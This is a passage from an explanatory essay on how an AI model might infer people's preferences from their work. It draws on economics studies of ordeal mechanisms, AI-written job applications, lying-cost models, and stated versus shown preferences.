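Alatas and colleagues estimate that having to apply deterred better-off households mainly because they expected to fail the test, so even a small effort seemed pointless. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the paper, they point out that time spent applying costs a rich person more money but may be a greater hardship for a poor one. An assistant has no test of preferences to combine with the effort it observes, so it can't count on the same result.

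Asking for a small effort can work without a test if the only question is whether people want something at all. J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* summarises a trial by Pascaline Dupas and colleagues (2016), who offered households free chlorine for their drinking water. Requiring them to redeem vouchers for it screened out 88 percent of the households that would have accepted the chlorine but not used it, and excluded few that would have used it. A redeemed voucher shows that a family wants chlorine, but it doesn't show whether the family wants it more than its neighbours do, which is the comparison an assistant needs when choosing among X, Y and Z.

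The assistant could correct for skill and spare time if it knew them, and both are easier to check than preferences. A calendar shows how busy Chloe is, and past projects show how fast Ana programs. But people who know about the correction may hide their abilities, as most skilled workers did in the experiment by Charness and colleagues.

### When an AI agent does the work

Job applications show what can happen when a display that used to take effort becomes easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. Before language models were common, a worker who tailored an application to the job had usually put effort into it, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Employers favored tailored applications. Tailoring an application more closely, by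 one standard deviation, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailored applications no longer predicted success. When workers wrote applications with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had generally taken less effort.

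Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the top fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Other studies suggest that applications still reveal something about ability. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which AI made evaluators 4 to 9 percent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models made cover letters less informative, but that recruiters who learned about the models placed more value on good letters written by people.

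A job application is useful only as a signal, whereas a month's work on X also gets X done. But AI can make work easier to fake too. Suppose the assistant judges what Ana cares about by how many documents she produces on each project. Her own AI agent can write a convincing month's worth of documents about Y with one day of her supervision. With 20 working days in a month, she gives up $25 of work on X instead of $100. Under plurality voting, faking now benefits her for any β below about 2.7 instead of 2/3.

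AI also reduces the share of the work that people do themselves. Under plurality, Ana is honest only if she does more than 40 percent of her and the assistant's combined work. To be honest under any mechanism, she would have to do more than 80 percent. Each task she hands to the assistant lowers β, so as assistants become more capable, people's own work becomes a less reliable guide to what they want.

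Watching how the principals use their agents might help. If each principal has a limited amount of agent time, Ana's agent can't work on X while it is pretending to care about Y. Her instructions to the agent would then require a sacrifice, as her own work did, but only if agent time is scarce enough for her to miss it.

### Exaggeration that the assistant can predict

Even if faking is too easy to keep people honest, their work may still be informative. In a model by the economist Navin Kartik (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, 2009), a person who wants to influence a decision can misrepresent the facts, but the penalty grows the further she strays from the truth. People exaggerate by a predictable amount, and the decision-maker allows for it.

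A simplified version shows how this works. Let *t* be the number of hours of maintenance that the assistant would choose if it knew the facts about Chloe's needs, and suppose that she always wants *b* hours more than that. Through her work, she displays a need for *m* hours. The assistant expects her to exaggerate, so it subtracts a fixed correction δ and chooses *m* − δ. Chloe wants to minimise

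(*m* − δ − *t* − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − *t*)².

The first term is her loss from getting too few or too many hours. The second is what the false display costs her, and *k* is larger when faking is more expensive. Her best choice is to exaggerate by (δ + *b*)/(1 + *k*) hours. The assistant's correction is right if δ equals this amount, which happens when

δ = *b*/*k*.

If *b* is 10 and *k* is 0.5, Chloe exaggerates by 20 hours, the assistant subtracts 20, and it ends up with the right number. She gains nothing by exaggerating, but if she were honest, the assistant would still subtract 20 hours and she would be worse off. This outcome is stable because each further hour of exaggeration is harder on Chloe than the last, so at some point she stops. The assistant that tried to decode Ana's lies had no such stable answer, because lying took her no effort.

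The assistant has to know *b* and *k* for this to work. Suppose Chloe starts using an AI agent that halves the effort of faking. She now exaggerates by 24 hours, and an assistant that still subtracts 20 will do four hours too many. As the assistant adjusts, she will exaggerate more, until the exaggeration and the correction both reach 40 hours. Principals also need room to exaggerate. Kartik's model has an upper limit on claims, and people with the most extreme positions bunch near it, so nobody can tell them apart.

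### Stating and showing when nobody has a reason to lie

Watching people can be useful even if they are all honest, because many find it hard to put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Participants first saw 13 pairs of lotteries with different chances of winning different amounts, and chose one lottery from each pair. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 more choices themselves.

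One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict each person's final choices from their earlier ones. Another had only the written instructions. Participants' bonuses could depend on what either agent chose, so they had good reason to express their preferences clearly and no reason to mislead. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 of the 296 people who finished, excluding those who wrote useless instructions or pasted in text.

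The agent that saw earlier choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones, and the agent with written instructions predicted 71 percent. Two earlier choices were as useful as the average set of instructions. Most of the difference came from how people wrote their instructions. When an AI wrote them instead, they worked about as well as the choices.

Three percentage points is a small advantage to weigh against the risk of staged work. If designers can ask a question that nobody gains by answering falsely, they may learn more from the answers than from watching people who have a reason to stage their work. But choices between lotteries are simpler than most of what colleagues want from an assistant, and the advantage could be larger for preferences that are harder to describe.

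The best method also varied from person to person. Past choices worked better for about half the participants, written instructions worked better for about a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.
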